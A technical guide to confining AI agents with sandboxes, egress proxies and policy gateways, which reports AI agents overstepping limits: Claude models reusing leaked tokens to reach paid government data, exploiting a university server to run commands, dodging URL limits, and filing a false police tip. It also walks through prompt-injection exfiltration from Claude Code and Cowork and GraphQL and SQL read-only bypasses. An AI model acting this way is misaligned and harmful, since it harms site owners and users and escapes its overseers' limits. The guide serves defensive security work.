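Claude.ai, the chat product, runs code in a container with gVisor, a layer that handles most of the code's requests so that they don't go straight to the host's kernel. Its files disappear when the session ends. The agent can't reach users' computers, so it can do little harm to them, but it also can't work on a folder stored there.

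Claude Code has to work on the user's own files. At launch, it could read freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic expected developers to be able to judge these requests. Within weeks, Anthropic saw approval fatigue, where people pay less attention to each request the more requests they get. Users approved about 93% of these requests.

Most of the requests may have been fine, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But in the earlier test, where Anthropic replaced one request with a dangerous command, few developers refused it. Experienced users also approve automatically about twice as often as new users, although they interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting helps only if they notice a problem before the damage is done.

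Anthropic then added the process sandbox. Inside it, the agent can read files and write in the workspace without asking, and the network is closed by default. Permission prompts fell by 84% in Anthropic's internal use in 2025, which leaves developers more time to read each remaining one. The figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

The automatic reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it lets through about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic presents it as one layer to use inside a sandbox.

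The boundary also has to exist before the agent reads anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received several reports of flaws in Claude Code, three of which let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloads a repository to review someone's changes, and it contains a settings file with a command that runs at start-up. Claude Code read that file before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, so the attacker's command ran before the developer could answer. Anthropic fixed these flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before loading the project's settings.

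Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge a shell command, so it has a boundary that doesn't depend on their approvals. Its virtual machine contains only the folders the user selects and Claude's own settings folder, while the user's credentials stay in the host's password store. Each session gets a limited token that Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own login. An agent that goes wrong can still ruin the selected folders, and it can reach further once the user connects other tools.

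### The pasted prompt

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested an attack that comes through the user. The researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code, in what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. Among routine setup steps, the prompt contained instructions to read the file that holds the user's Amazon cloud credentials, encode its contents and send them to an outside address. The employee pasted it into Claude Code. Anthropic ran the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

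All 25 runs used one prompt, so the result doesn't show how often such attacks succeed in general. It does show that a model's resistance to prompt injection may not help here. On a prompt injection benchmark, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 was about 0.1% for single attempts and 5–6% when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. Defences against injection look for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but in the February exercise the user had typed the instruction, so there was no conflict to find. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

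A sandbox that hid the file would have stopped Claude from reading the credentials, and a closed network would have kept them from leaving. The built-in sandbox hides the file only if someone adds it to the list of blocked files. With default settings, the only protection might be a prompt asking whether to allow a new address, and a person who has just pasted the instructions could easily say yes. An administrator can instead have the sandbox refuse every address that isn't already on the list of allowed addresses.

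The prompt then became a hazard when researchers shared it in Anthropic's internal chat. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read the messages, and the researchers added a distinctive marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Data leaving through an allowed address

Claude Cowork already had egress control when Anthropic released it as a research preview in January 2026. Its proxy allowed connections only to a list of domains, which included Anthropic's own API because the product can't work without it. Two days after the release, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security company PromptArmor, showed that files could leave through that API. PromptArmor said Anthropic already knew about the underlying flaw and had not fixed it.

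The attack starts with a malicious file in the folder the user has shared with Cowork. The file contains hidden instructions and a key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude reads the file, follows the instructions, collects other files from the folder and uploads them through Anthropic's API with the attacker's key. The proxy allows the connection because Anthropic is on the list. The key is valid, so Anthropic's servers store the files in the attacker's account, where the attacker can download them.

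The virtual machine worked as intended throughout. The proxy checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it.

Anthropic fixed this with another proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts all traffic to Anthropic's API. It passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. The servers couldn't easily make this check themselves, because requests from Cowork look like any other customer's. A company building a similar system could put the proxy on the host, just outside the virtual machine, where a compromised agent would find it harder to tamper with.

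Anthropic now treats each entry on the list of allowed domains as a "capability grant". Allowing a domain lets the agent use every function available there, with any account for which it has a key. For example, an agent allowed to download packages from a public software registry may also be able to publish a package there with an attacker's key and put stolen files inside. Before adding a domain, the operator should check whether strangers can open accounts there and whether those accounts can receive data. If both are true, the proxy has to check the account or the operation as well as the address.

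A proxy can check those details only if it can read the traffic, which is normally encrypted. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks only the hostname the program requests. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that allowing broad domains such as github.com can let data out. It also warns of domain fronting, in which a program names an allowed host when it connects but requests a different one inside the encrypted traffic. To catch domain fronting, the operator can install a proxy that decrypts, inspects and re-encrypts the traffic. That proxy can read everything the agent sends, including passwords, so it needs strong protection.

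### Working around restrictions

Unlike those two attacks, the unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic reported in October 2026 didn't involve an attacker, so they are better evidence of what agents do when a restriction gets in the way. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic describes most of the behavior as persistence. When Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

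Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes an evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 had to identify the location shown in a photo. The model couldn't click on web pages, so it found working access tokens in a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every visitor's browser, and used them to query the map's server directly. The public could get that data only for a fee. In another case, a state agency's dashboard gave each visitor a token, and the same model used one to query the database without paying.

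When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a script on the university's server that would send back any file requested, including the script's own code. The model read the code, found a flaw that let it run commands on the server, and finished its calculations there.

Some of Anthropic's page-fetching tools limit the length of a web address, partly to block injection attacks. Several models got past this limit with the link-shortening trick mentioned earlier, because the shortened address passed the check and led to the same page. The proxy in Cowork had a similar weakness, since unwanted requests could also pass its check.

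Anthropic found these cases by searching its records for problems, so they don't show how often an agent behaves this way. But they show that removing credentials from the agent's machine isn't enough, because the tokens for the map and the dashboard came from the websites themselves, and an agent with open web access can find others like them. An egress allowlist limited to the sites the task needed would have kept the agent away from many such pages, but not from the map's server if the task required the map.

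An egress proxy that reads the traffic can also limit what the agent does on a permitted site. During an evaluation in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms. A proxy that allowed ordinary page requests and refused form submissions would probably have blocked the tip. The police marked it as spam, and Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that US officials now require AI companies to notify affected parties of such incidents.

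Anthropic has since cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations, moved some of them to offline copies of websites, and heavily restricted what its page-fetching tools can do.

### What confinement costs

A virtual machine takes longer to start than a process sandbox, and it can fail to start. In Cowork's first design, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, so any start-up failure made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop, the part that calls the model and determines the next step, onto the host and kept only code execution in the virtual machine. Claude can now help the user fix a broken virtual machine. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still restricts the code.

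Local MCP servers also moved to the host. They were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and broke when it was updated, and some had to communicate with programs on the host. The virtual machine no longer confines these servers, so administrators have to decide which ones to allow.

Splitting the agent this way can also slow it down if the two parts are on different machines. Listen Labs, which chose to keep its whole agent inside the sandbox, estimates that each call across the network adds about 100 milliseconds. A task with 300 calls would take an extra 30 seconds, which matters more when someone is waiting for an answer than when the task runs overnight.

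Some ordinary tools don't work in a process sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox is incompatible with Docker, which runs containers, and with a file-watching program used by the testing tool Jest. Most database programs can't connect even to an allowed host, because they don't use the settings that direct traffic to the proxy. Claude Code lets developers list commands that run outside the sandbox, but exempting Docker can let the agent write a configuration file in the workspace and have Docker act on it with the user's full access. Running such tools in a separate virtual machine takes more work but keeps them confined.

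The defaults also let Claude Code work outside the sandbox to finish a task. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, usually after the user or the automatic reviewer approves. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. An organisation that relies on the sandbox should turn off both fallbacks with the settings allowUnsandboxedCommands and failIfUnavailable, although some tasks will then stop.

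Custom components deserve the most suspicion. In Anthropic's experience, the hypervisors, gVisor and the kernel's filters were dependable, but its own proxy failed in Cowork. An operator can avoid some of this risk by using established software for the boundary and keeping custom code short enough to review.

A virtual machine also hides the agent from the endpoint detection and response (EDR) software that many companies install on every computer to look for suspicious files and processes. Cowork's virtual machine appears to this software as a single process, and the software can't inspect the programs inside. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, which helps an investigation but can't replace live monitoring. If all traffic from the virtual machine has to pass through a proxy or gateway on the host, the security team can at least watch those connections as they happen.

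## Placing a gateway in front of a tool

A well-confined agent can reach the outside only through the gateway. The gateway holds the tool's credential and allows or refuses each call, so it can limit operations even when the tool has no role or token that does so. For example, a gateway holding Railway's production token can forward a request to add a domain and refuse one to delete the volume.

### One call from start to finish

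When an agent asks the gateway to add shop.example.com to the production environment, the gateway first has to establish which agent is calling, using evidence that the agent can't alter. This is commonly a signed token from the company's sign-in server that names the agent, the service the token is meant for and its expiry time. The agent can read its token, but if it changes "domain-agent" to "admin-agent", the signature no longer matches. A gateway on the same host can also identify the agent by its connection, for example through a socket that only one container can open. The gateway can't trust a name or role that the agent writes into the request, because an injected instruction can make the agent write a false one.

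The connector then translates the raw request into an operation, a resource and named fields, in this case "add domain", "production" and the domain's name. The web address alone is often not enough to do this. Railway's API, like many others, uses the query language GraphQL, which sends every operation to the same address and describes it in the body of the request, so a proxy that reads only addresses can't distinguish adding a domain from deleting a volume. One GraphQL request can also contain several operations, so the connector has to check all of them or refuse the whole request. Resources usually appear as long identifiers, and the connector should look up which environment each one belongs to, since a label supplied by the agent could be wrong.

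The gateway passes the caller, operation, resource and fields to a policy engine, a program that compares them with written rules and returns a decision. If the engine denies the call, the agent gets an error and the call never reaches the tool.

If the request is approved, it's safest for the gateway to build a new one from the fields the connector read, because the tool might interpret the agent's original text differently. For example, a request that gives the environment twice, first as staging and then as production, could pass a check of the first value while the tool acts on the second. The gateway also discards any credential the agent attached, because an attacker may have supplied it, as happened in the attack on Claude Cowork. It then attaches the tool's real credential and sends the request.

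For each call, the gateway records the agent, operation, resource, decision and the rule behind the decision, then adds the tool's response when it arrives. If all agents share the gateway's credential, the tool's own log shows the same account for every call, so only the gateway's log can show which agent made each one. The gateway's log should leave out tokens because, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), attackers who obtain tokens that a server has logged can make requests that appear legitimate.

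The next call goes through all these steps again. Reusing the last decision would save a few milliseconds but bring back the stale permissions that the attacker exploited in the six agencies' support-ticket scenario.

### Keeping the credential away from the agent

When the gateway alone holds the tool's credential, an attacker who hijacks the agent can still misuse any call the gateway allows, but can't steal the credential and use it elsewhere.

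This makes the gateway a potential confused deputy, because it uses its own broad authority to act for callers that have less. It avoids the fault in Hardy's compiler only if it checks each call against the permissions of the agent that sent it. A gateway that checks only whether the caller is "one of our agents" gives every agent the combined permissions of all of them.

The gateway can authenticate to the tool with a stored secret, such as an API key, or with a short-lived token that it requests for that tool. A stored API key works with almost any tool, and the operator can replace it in one place without changing the agents. But a stolen key works until someone revokes it, so short-lived tokens are better where the tool accepts them, as they are for an agent's own account.

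In OAuth's client credentials method, the gateway exchanges its own stored secret for a temporary token. The gateway still holds a secret, but it sends that secret only to the authorization server, not to the tool, and workload identity can sometimes replace it. A short lifetime doesn't narrow what a token permits. The PocketOS agent needed only one request to delete a volume, so a ten-minute token with the same permissions would have been just as destructive.

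Each tool should have its own credential. If several tools accept the same token, someone who breaks into one of them can use the token at the others.

### What MCP requires

A gateway for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) acts as a server to the agent and as a client to whatever is behind it. Authorization is optional in MCP, but a server that supports it must check that each token was meant for that server, so clients have to name the server when they request a token. If the server calls another service, it must not pass on the token it received from the client and needs a separate one from that service's authorization server.

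A gateway needs this ban on "token passthrough" because, if the tool accepted the same token as the gateway, the agent could send it directly to the tool and skip the gateway's checks. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that passthrough also makes the audit trail unreliable, because the service that receives a forwarded request may log it under an identity other than the forwarding server's. Someone with a stolen token could also extract data through a server that doesn't check tokens.

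The rule doesn't specify how the server gets its second token when it acts for a user. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) notes that the specification leaves this to each developer and that companies are improvising. One option is token exchange, if the tool's authorization server supports it. If the tool accepts only a permanent API key, using that key complies with the ban because it was never the client's token.

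An MCP gateway can also become a confused deputy during sign-in. Suppose it connects many client programs to one outside service, where it is registered under a single fixed ID. A user approves the connection once, and the service stores a cookie in the user's browser recording the approval. An attacker then registers a new client with the gateway, with a return address the attacker controls, and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips its consent page. The gateway sends an authorization code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges the code for a token and acts as the user. To prevent this, the gateway must ask the user to approve each client before it contacts the outside service, and must accept only the exact return address the client registered. MCP has deprecated the type of registration this attack uses, but some servers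 still support it.

These rules cover servers that agents reach over the web. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server that the agent's software starts locally should instead take its credentials from the environment. This usually means environment variables, which the agent's shell commands may be able to read. An operator who wants to keep a tool's key from the agent should therefore run that tool's MCP server on another machine or under another system account.

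### Refusing by default

A gateway can allow everything except a list of forbidden calls, or refuse everything except a list of permitted ones. The first is quicker to set up but much weaker. In the hosting example, blocking the 5 permanent deletions leaves 35 operations open. If the vendor adds a new operation that empties an environment, it stays open until someone notices. So does an old operation that people have forgotten, like the one the PocketOS agent used. With default denial, as with a closed network, forgetting an entry makes a task fail, which reveals the omission.

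The rule below lets one agent add domains in production. It is written in Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and follows the format in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. The gateway's identifier is shortened.

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"HostingTool__add_domain",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"...gateway/hosting-gateway"
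) when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "domain-agent" &&
  context.input.environment == "production"
};
```

The first line inside the brackets requires a caller who has signed in with OAuth, and the second names the only permitted operation. The "resource" in the third line is the gateway, not the hosting environment. The last condition limits access by environment, which it reads from the call. Without that condition, a gateway with an account-wide token would let the agent add domains in all six environments.

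Cedar refuses any call that no rule permits, so if this is the only rule, the agent can do nothing else through the gateway. It would need a second rule to remove domains. Cedar also has "forbid" rules, which override every "permit" rule. During an incident, an operator can add one that forbids all domain changes and delete it afterwards, without editing the other rules. An exception in a forbid rule doesn't grant permission. If the rule forbids domain changes "unless" the caller is domain-agent, that agent still needs a permit rule.

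Some policy engines need an explicit default. In Open Policy Agent, another open-source engine, policy writers usually put `default allow = false` at the top. The gateway should also refuse calls when the engine returns an error or doesn't answer.

A rule can differ from what its author meant. AWS's example is supposed to allow refunds of $500 or less, but its condition is "less than 500", so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. That mistake is harmless, but one that allowed too much might not be. A reviewer should therefore read the rule as well as its description.

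### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

Before an agent calls a tool through MCP, its software requests the server's list of tools. A gateway can remove tools the agent isn't allowed to use from that list and reject calls to them. The open-source gateway agentgateway does both with the same rules.

Removing a tool from the list makes the model unlikely to try it. A shorter list also leaves the model fewer wrong choices and takes up less of its context window. Hiding forbidden tools may also save the operator some trouble with persistent agents, because an agent that never sees a forbidden tool has no refusal to work around.

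But a program can still call a tool that isn't on the list. An injected instruction can contain the tool's name, the model can guess it, or the agent's software may have kept a list from before the operator withdrew a permission. Learn Cloud Native (2026) demonstrates this with agentgateway and a test server. A one-line rule permits only the tool "echo", so the gateway hides the others. Someone can still call the hidden tool "get-sum" by writing the request by hand, and the call-time check has to stop it.

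The list also can't show limits that depend on a call's details. According to AWS, its AgentCore platform, which the Cedar rule above was written for, lists a tool if the rules would permit at least one possible call to it. The domain agent would therefore see "add domain" listed, but the gateway would refuse a call that named staging.

Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, make the best case for hiding tools. They treat every visible tool as temporary authority. An agent asked to summarize an email doesn't need to send or delete any, so their method hides the sending tool until a trusted step has taken place, such as the user confirming the recipient. In their benchmark and in trials with seven hosted models, this eliminated the targeted injected calls to high-risk tools. The defence failed when the injected text could forge the confirmation, and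 it doesn't prevent misuse of a tool once it is visible.

Their guarantee also assumes that the surrounding software rejects any call to a hidden tool. Hiding tools therefore depends on this call-time check. The check works without hiding, so an operator who has time to build only one should build the check.

### The *Prompts Don't Protect* experiment

In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) compared a written rule with a gateway that hides tools. The test used 507 tool descriptions modelled on real services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack. Each tool belonged to one domain, such as payments or analytics, and each agent was allowed to use the tools in one domain.

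Uppala wrote 200 tasks that tempted an agent to use a tool from another domain. The user named the forbidden operation in a quarter of the tasks, only implied it in a quarter, claimed special authority in a quarter, and led up to it from a harmless request in the rest. In one task, the user told an analytics agent, "I'm the CFO", and asked it to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

Three models each did every task under three conditions. In the first, the model saw the tools of both domains with no guidance. In the second, it saw the same tools with a prompt that listed the permitted ones and forbade the rest. In the third, it saw only the permitted tools. The model saw between 71 and 182 tools in the first two conditions. The table shows the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

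| Model | No guidance | Rule in the prompt | Forbidden tools hidden by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The written rule helped Llama a great deal and Qwen very little. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most susceptible to claims of authority, choosing a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and in 22% with the rule.

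These percentages probably overstate how often the models would break such a rule in practice. Uppala's settings forced the model to choose a tool every time, so it could not decline a task. In a further test, the models could answer without calling a tool, and 100 of the requests were impossible to fulfil with the permitted tools. With only the written rule, Haiku made no call in 99% of those. The two tests used different tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a model free to decline would do better. Two of the three models are also small and old by late 2026. The experiment is good evidence that a written rule can fail and that its success varies widely between models, but it doesn't give a failure rate for current agents.

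The 0% follows from the design, as Uppala acknowledges. The model had to choose from a list that contained no forbidden tools, so any model would get the same result. Uppala's proxy also checks permissions again when a call arrives, which covers cases where the model names a hidden tool anyway.

Hiding tools had mixed effects on ordinary work. On 140 legitimate requests, Llama's success rate rose from 77.9% with the written rule to 82.1% with the proxy, while Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%. The proxy didn't refuse any legitimate call, so the differences came from how the models chose among the tools they could see. Llama still called a tool for 71% of the impossible requests, so an agent that can't find the right tool may use a wrong one it is allowed to use.

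The proxy added little delay compared with the half a second to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. It produced the filtered list in a median of 1.5 milliseconds, and in 4.4 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases, with most of that time spent on a database query. Uppala measured the proxy's delay on one machine without network delays or heavy traffic, so a production gateway will be slower.

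The threat model is narrow. Uppala assumes that nobody has stolen the key that signs the agents' tokens or planted malicious descriptions in the list of tools. The proxy also doesn't stop an agent from passing a task to a second agent with broader permissions. And because its rules grant access by domain, an agent allowed to use payments tools can use all of them on every account. Uppala counts none of that as unauthorised in the experiment, although much of it could exceed what a task needs.

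### Choosing a form of gateway

Gateways differ mainly in how many tools they cover, and wide coverage generally means more damage if someone takes over the gateway.

| Form | Coverage | Effort | Damage if compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow wrapper with a few fixed functions | Those functions of one tool | Low at first, but each new function needs code | Everything that one tool's credential permits |
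| HTTP proxy | Any web API, including calls from scripts | High, with a connector for each API and decryption of the traffic | All credentials it attaches and all traffic it can read |
| MCP gateway shared by many tools | Every tool that agents call through it, but no calls made by other means | Moderate, with one installation and rules for each tool | The credentials for all connected tools |
| Proxy beside each agent | One agent's calls | High with many agents, because each copy needs updates | That agent's credentials |

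A narrow wrapper is usually the best first step for a tool with one dangerous key. It accepts only a few kinds of request and builds the tool's request itself, so it needs no general connector. For example, a wrapper whose only function is "add this domain to production" contains no code for deleting a volume.

InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* describes a gateway that only lets agents apply a prepared change, called a plan, to a company's servers. The agent sends the plan's location, its hash (a fingerprint of the file's contents) and the target environment. The gateway takes the agent's identity from its token or certificate and requests a decision from Open Policy Agent. The rules let one agent change any environment and another change only development and staging. They also require a registered hash, block plans whose file names end in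 "-destroy.plan", and allow changes only during working hours. Approved requests go into a queue, and a separate short-lived program carries them out. For high-risk changes, InfoQ suggests that the gateway return "pending" until a person has issued a signed approval.

The sample code enforces less than these rules suggest. InfoQ calls it a demonstration and acknowledges that nothing binds the approved hash to the plan that the program executes. The program applies whatever is in a fixed folder, so someone who can change that folder could have one plan approved and another carried out. The working hours are 9:00 to 17:00 UTC in the description, but the code applies those hours in New York time. The code would therefore allow a change at 20:00 UTC on a Tuesday in December, when it is 15:00 in New York, although the description rules it out.

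An HTTP proxy suits agents that write their own scripts, because it also covers calls that no MCP server offers. A shared MCP gateway is easier to build, since MCP calls already name the tool and its arguments. The July 2026 version of MCP puts the method and the tool's name in headers. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, a post by a vendor of access-control software, recommends checking these headers before calling the policy engine. The gateway should check that the headers match the request body, because the tool may act on the body.

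Giving each agent its own proxy limits the damage from a single break-in but creates more places to break into. Suppose 30 agents each use two of six tools. A shared gateway holds six credentials in one place. Thirty separate proxies hold 60 copies, but an attacker who takes over one proxy reaches only two tools. But if a tool issues only one unrestricted key, every proxy for that tool holds the same key, and a leak from any of them exposes the whole tool. A shared gateway is better in that case, preferably with a narrow wrapper behind it for the most dangerous tool.

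Any slow gateway tempts people to bypass it, so InfoQ sets a target of under 100 milliseconds for each policy decision. If a shared gateway fails, every agent that depends on it stops, so the operator may need to keep a second copy running.

### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AgentCore combines most of these parts in a commercial product. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* describes how agents authenticate to its gateway and how the gateway authenticates to tools. Agents present tokens from the company's own sign-in provider, and the operator specifies which applications the gateway accepts. Each tool behind the gateway has exactly one authentication setup. Functions on Amazon's cloud use a role with its own permissions, and outside web APIs use an API key or OAuth client credentials. A separate service stores these secrets, so an agent can use a hosting company that offers only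 one broad key through the gateway without receiving the key.

The gateway checks every call against rules written in Cedar, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS released this feature for general use in March 2026. The rules can refer to the user's role, the tool's inputs and the time of day. In one of AWS's examples, clinicians can reschedule appointments only for their own patients. Staff can also describe a rule in plain English and have the service convert it to Cedar, which makes it more important to read the converted rule.

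A new set of rules can run in LOG_ONLY mode, which records whether the gateway would have allowed or refused each call but doesn't block anything, so the operator can find rules that are too strict before they interrupt real work. The log can also mislead a reviewer, because it may show a refusal for a call that went through. Anyone judging whether AgentCore restricts an agent should first check that the rules are in ENFORCE mode.

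The gateway runs under its own cloud role, which needs permission to use the policy engine. AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions* warns that the role created by AgentCore's command-line program lacks this permission. Until someone adds it, the gateway refuses every call, which is the safe way to fail. In LOG_ONLY mode, though, one missing permission causes failures without a proper error message, and the problem appears only when the operator starts enforcing the rules. AWS also recommends a separate role for the administrators who write the rules. No agent should be able to use that role, because the agent could then permit itself anything the gateway's credentials allow.

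In December 2026, AWS announced AWS IAM for Agents and a preview of AWS Greenlight. IAM for Agents gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*, which should make it easier to write rules for a single agent. Greenlight uses a language model to draft rules from a company's procedures and tool-call logs. It then uses mathematical logic to find conflicting rules and any routes to resources outside the agent's approved access, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). Before accepting a change, a team can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked. The logic can establish what access the rules permit, but a person still has to decide whether the task needs that access.

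AgentCore's rules apply only to calls that pass through its gateway. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* reports that researchers at Zenity Labs could obtain an agent's temporary cloud credentials with a single prompt. The default role behind those credentials was so broad that an attacker could read the source code and stored conversations of other agents in the same account and region. AWS had closed that route by February 2026, but the excessive permissions remained until at least September. An operator who uses the gateway therefore also has to check what the agent's own cloud role permits.

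## Writing gateway rules for arguments, results and sequences of calls

The Cedar rule for the domain agent names one tool, one agent and one environment, but it accepts any domain name. An attacker who hijacked the agent could attach their own domain to the company's live site, and the gateway would forward the request. Requiring the name to match `*.example.com` prevents this. The dot before "example" matters because a rule for any name ending in "example.com" would also accept "badexample.com".

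Permission to use a whole tool often leaves the arguments of each call unrestricted. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. OAuth can grant the agent permission to transfer money, but the bank never learns what amount or recipient the user specified. Even a limit of $500 per transfer would let the agent pay $499 when the user asked for $100.

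Results need rules too, because an agent that may look up an order can receive the customer's home address in the same reply. Sequences of calls also need rules, because an agent that may refund up to $500 at a time can still pay out $20,000 in fifty refunds of $400.

Developers can't rely on their agent framework to make these checks. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none authorizes each call and its arguments before running it.

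### Reading a request as the tool will

A rule about arguments works only if the gateway and the tool agree on what a request means. This is hard with GraphQL, because the gateway has to read the operation from the request's body and the caller chooses some of the names there. In a hypothetical hosting API, the following request deletes a volume:

```
mutation ListDomains {
  addDomain: deleteVolume(id: "vol-7")
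}
```

A gateway would misjudge the call if it relied on either the request's label, "ListDomains", or the result's label, "addDomain".

A GraphQL request can contain several operations, with a separate field selecting which one to run, so checking only the first isn't enough. Arguments may be in a separate list of variables, and some servers accept several requests in one message. The gateway therefore needs a GraphQL parser and the tool's schema, and it should refuse anything it can't fully interpret.

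The gateway also has to check every field in a read query, because GraphQL lets a caller follow links from one object to another. A query about a domain might continue to the domain's environment and then to the secrets stored there.

If an agent needs only a few operations, the operator can store one approved GraphQL request for adding a domain and another for removing one, and let the agent supply only the domain's name. The agent then writes no queries that the gateway could misinterpret.

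Filters that search for forbidden words have similar trouble with SQL. A filter that blocks "delete" would refuse a harmless query on a column called "deleted_at". But it would allow a query that calls a stored function that deletes rows, because the word appears only in the function's code.

### Read-only servers that could write

Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes how Anthropic's sample MCP server for PostgreSQL failed to keep agents from changing data. The server ran each query inside a read-only transaction, in which PostgreSQL refuses writes. But an agent could put several statements in one query, including one that ended the transaction early and so removed the read-only limit. PostgreSQL would then run the remaining statements with all the permissions of the server's login.

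Anthropic fixed the source code in May 2025 and archived the project the same day. The published package still had the flaw that August, when people were downloading it about 21,000 times a week.

A read-only database role is a more reliable limit. PostgreSQL checks every statement against the role's permissions, regardless of how many statements arrive or in what order. But the role doesn't separate callers who share a connection. Datadog Security Labs showed that one caller could change the time limit for queries and make later callers' queries fail. The server can prevent this by accepting only one statement per call and opening a new connection for each call.

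Other database servers for agents have made related mistakes. One checked whether the text began with SELECT, although more statements could follow, according to an entry in the vulnerability database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. Forkast reports a gap in the parser of another, Postgres MCP Pro. AWS's PostgreSQL server compared queries with an incomplete list of forbidden inputs, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026). Five days later, AWS disclosed in *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) that a planted statement could get past the same server's read-only check and run commands on the machine hosting the database.

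AWS corrected its server in version 1.1.7, but it calls a role with minimal privileges "the strongest control" because the database then enforces the limit whatever SQL arrives. It also recommends making the role's transactions read-only. If the operator does this with a default setting, a session can change it back, so the role's lack of write permissions is the main protection against writes. The operator should also check which stored functions the role can run, because some run with their owner's permissions and could act as a confused deputy, writing on the agent's behalf.

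### Redpanda's out-of-band enforcement

Most coarse tools have nothing like a database role, so the gateway has to supply the missing limits. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) presents a detailed design for this, called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement. "Out-of-band" means that the rules are kept where the agent cannot read or change them. The authors work for the data company Redpanda, which runs a production version, so they have an interest in the design looking good. Their published results come from a simplified prototype, released with the test data.

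After the connector translates a call, the gate refuses it, permits it, or holds it for someone else to decide. The gateway may narrow a permitted call before sending it, for example by adding a condition to a search or lowering the number of records requested.

When the tool responds, the gateway removes records the agent is not allowed to see, then removes or masks fields in the remaining records. The order matters because the rule for keeping a record may depend on a field the agent never sees, such as the person assigned to an issue. Finally, the gateway cleans up the rest of the response, which can include counts, error messages and links to further pages.

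Two sets of rules determine what happens at each stage. The data owner writes one set, and only those rules can permit a call. The agent's developer can write another set, which can refuse or narrow what the owner permits. The developer therefore can't give an agent access that the data owner withheld.

Millstone and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, the order of the rules makes no difference and an agent's rules can never expand the access that the owner's rules allow. The result covers added restrictions, so access can still grow if the owner adds a rule that permits something.

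The paper expresses the effect on a completed exchange, meaning the request that reached the tool and the response that reached the agent, as

t ∈ T(C) ∩ T(Π)

Here t is the exchange, T(C) is the set of exchanges that the credential allows, and T(Π) is the set allowed by Π, the combined plan from both sets of rules. Every completed exchange is in both sets, so broadening one set can't let the agent complete an exchange that the other excludes.

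The guarantee depends on the gateway identifying which agent is calling. An agent with no rules of its own gets everything the owner's rules permit, so an operator may want to refuse unregistered agents.

### A Jira search with numbers

Suppose a company keeps 20,000 issues in the issue tracker Jira, across 40 projects, and each issue has 10 fields. An agent has to summarize the open issues in the Payments project. Its credential lets it read everything. The data owner permits searches in every project except personnel and allows six of the fields, including summary, status and priority. The agent's rules limit it to Payments and four fields: summary, status, priority and the reporter's email address. The owner doesn't allow the email address.

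| | Credential | Owner's rules | Agent's rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues | 20,000 | 19,500 outside personnel | 800 in Payments | 800 |
| Issues per response | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Fields | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 that both allow |

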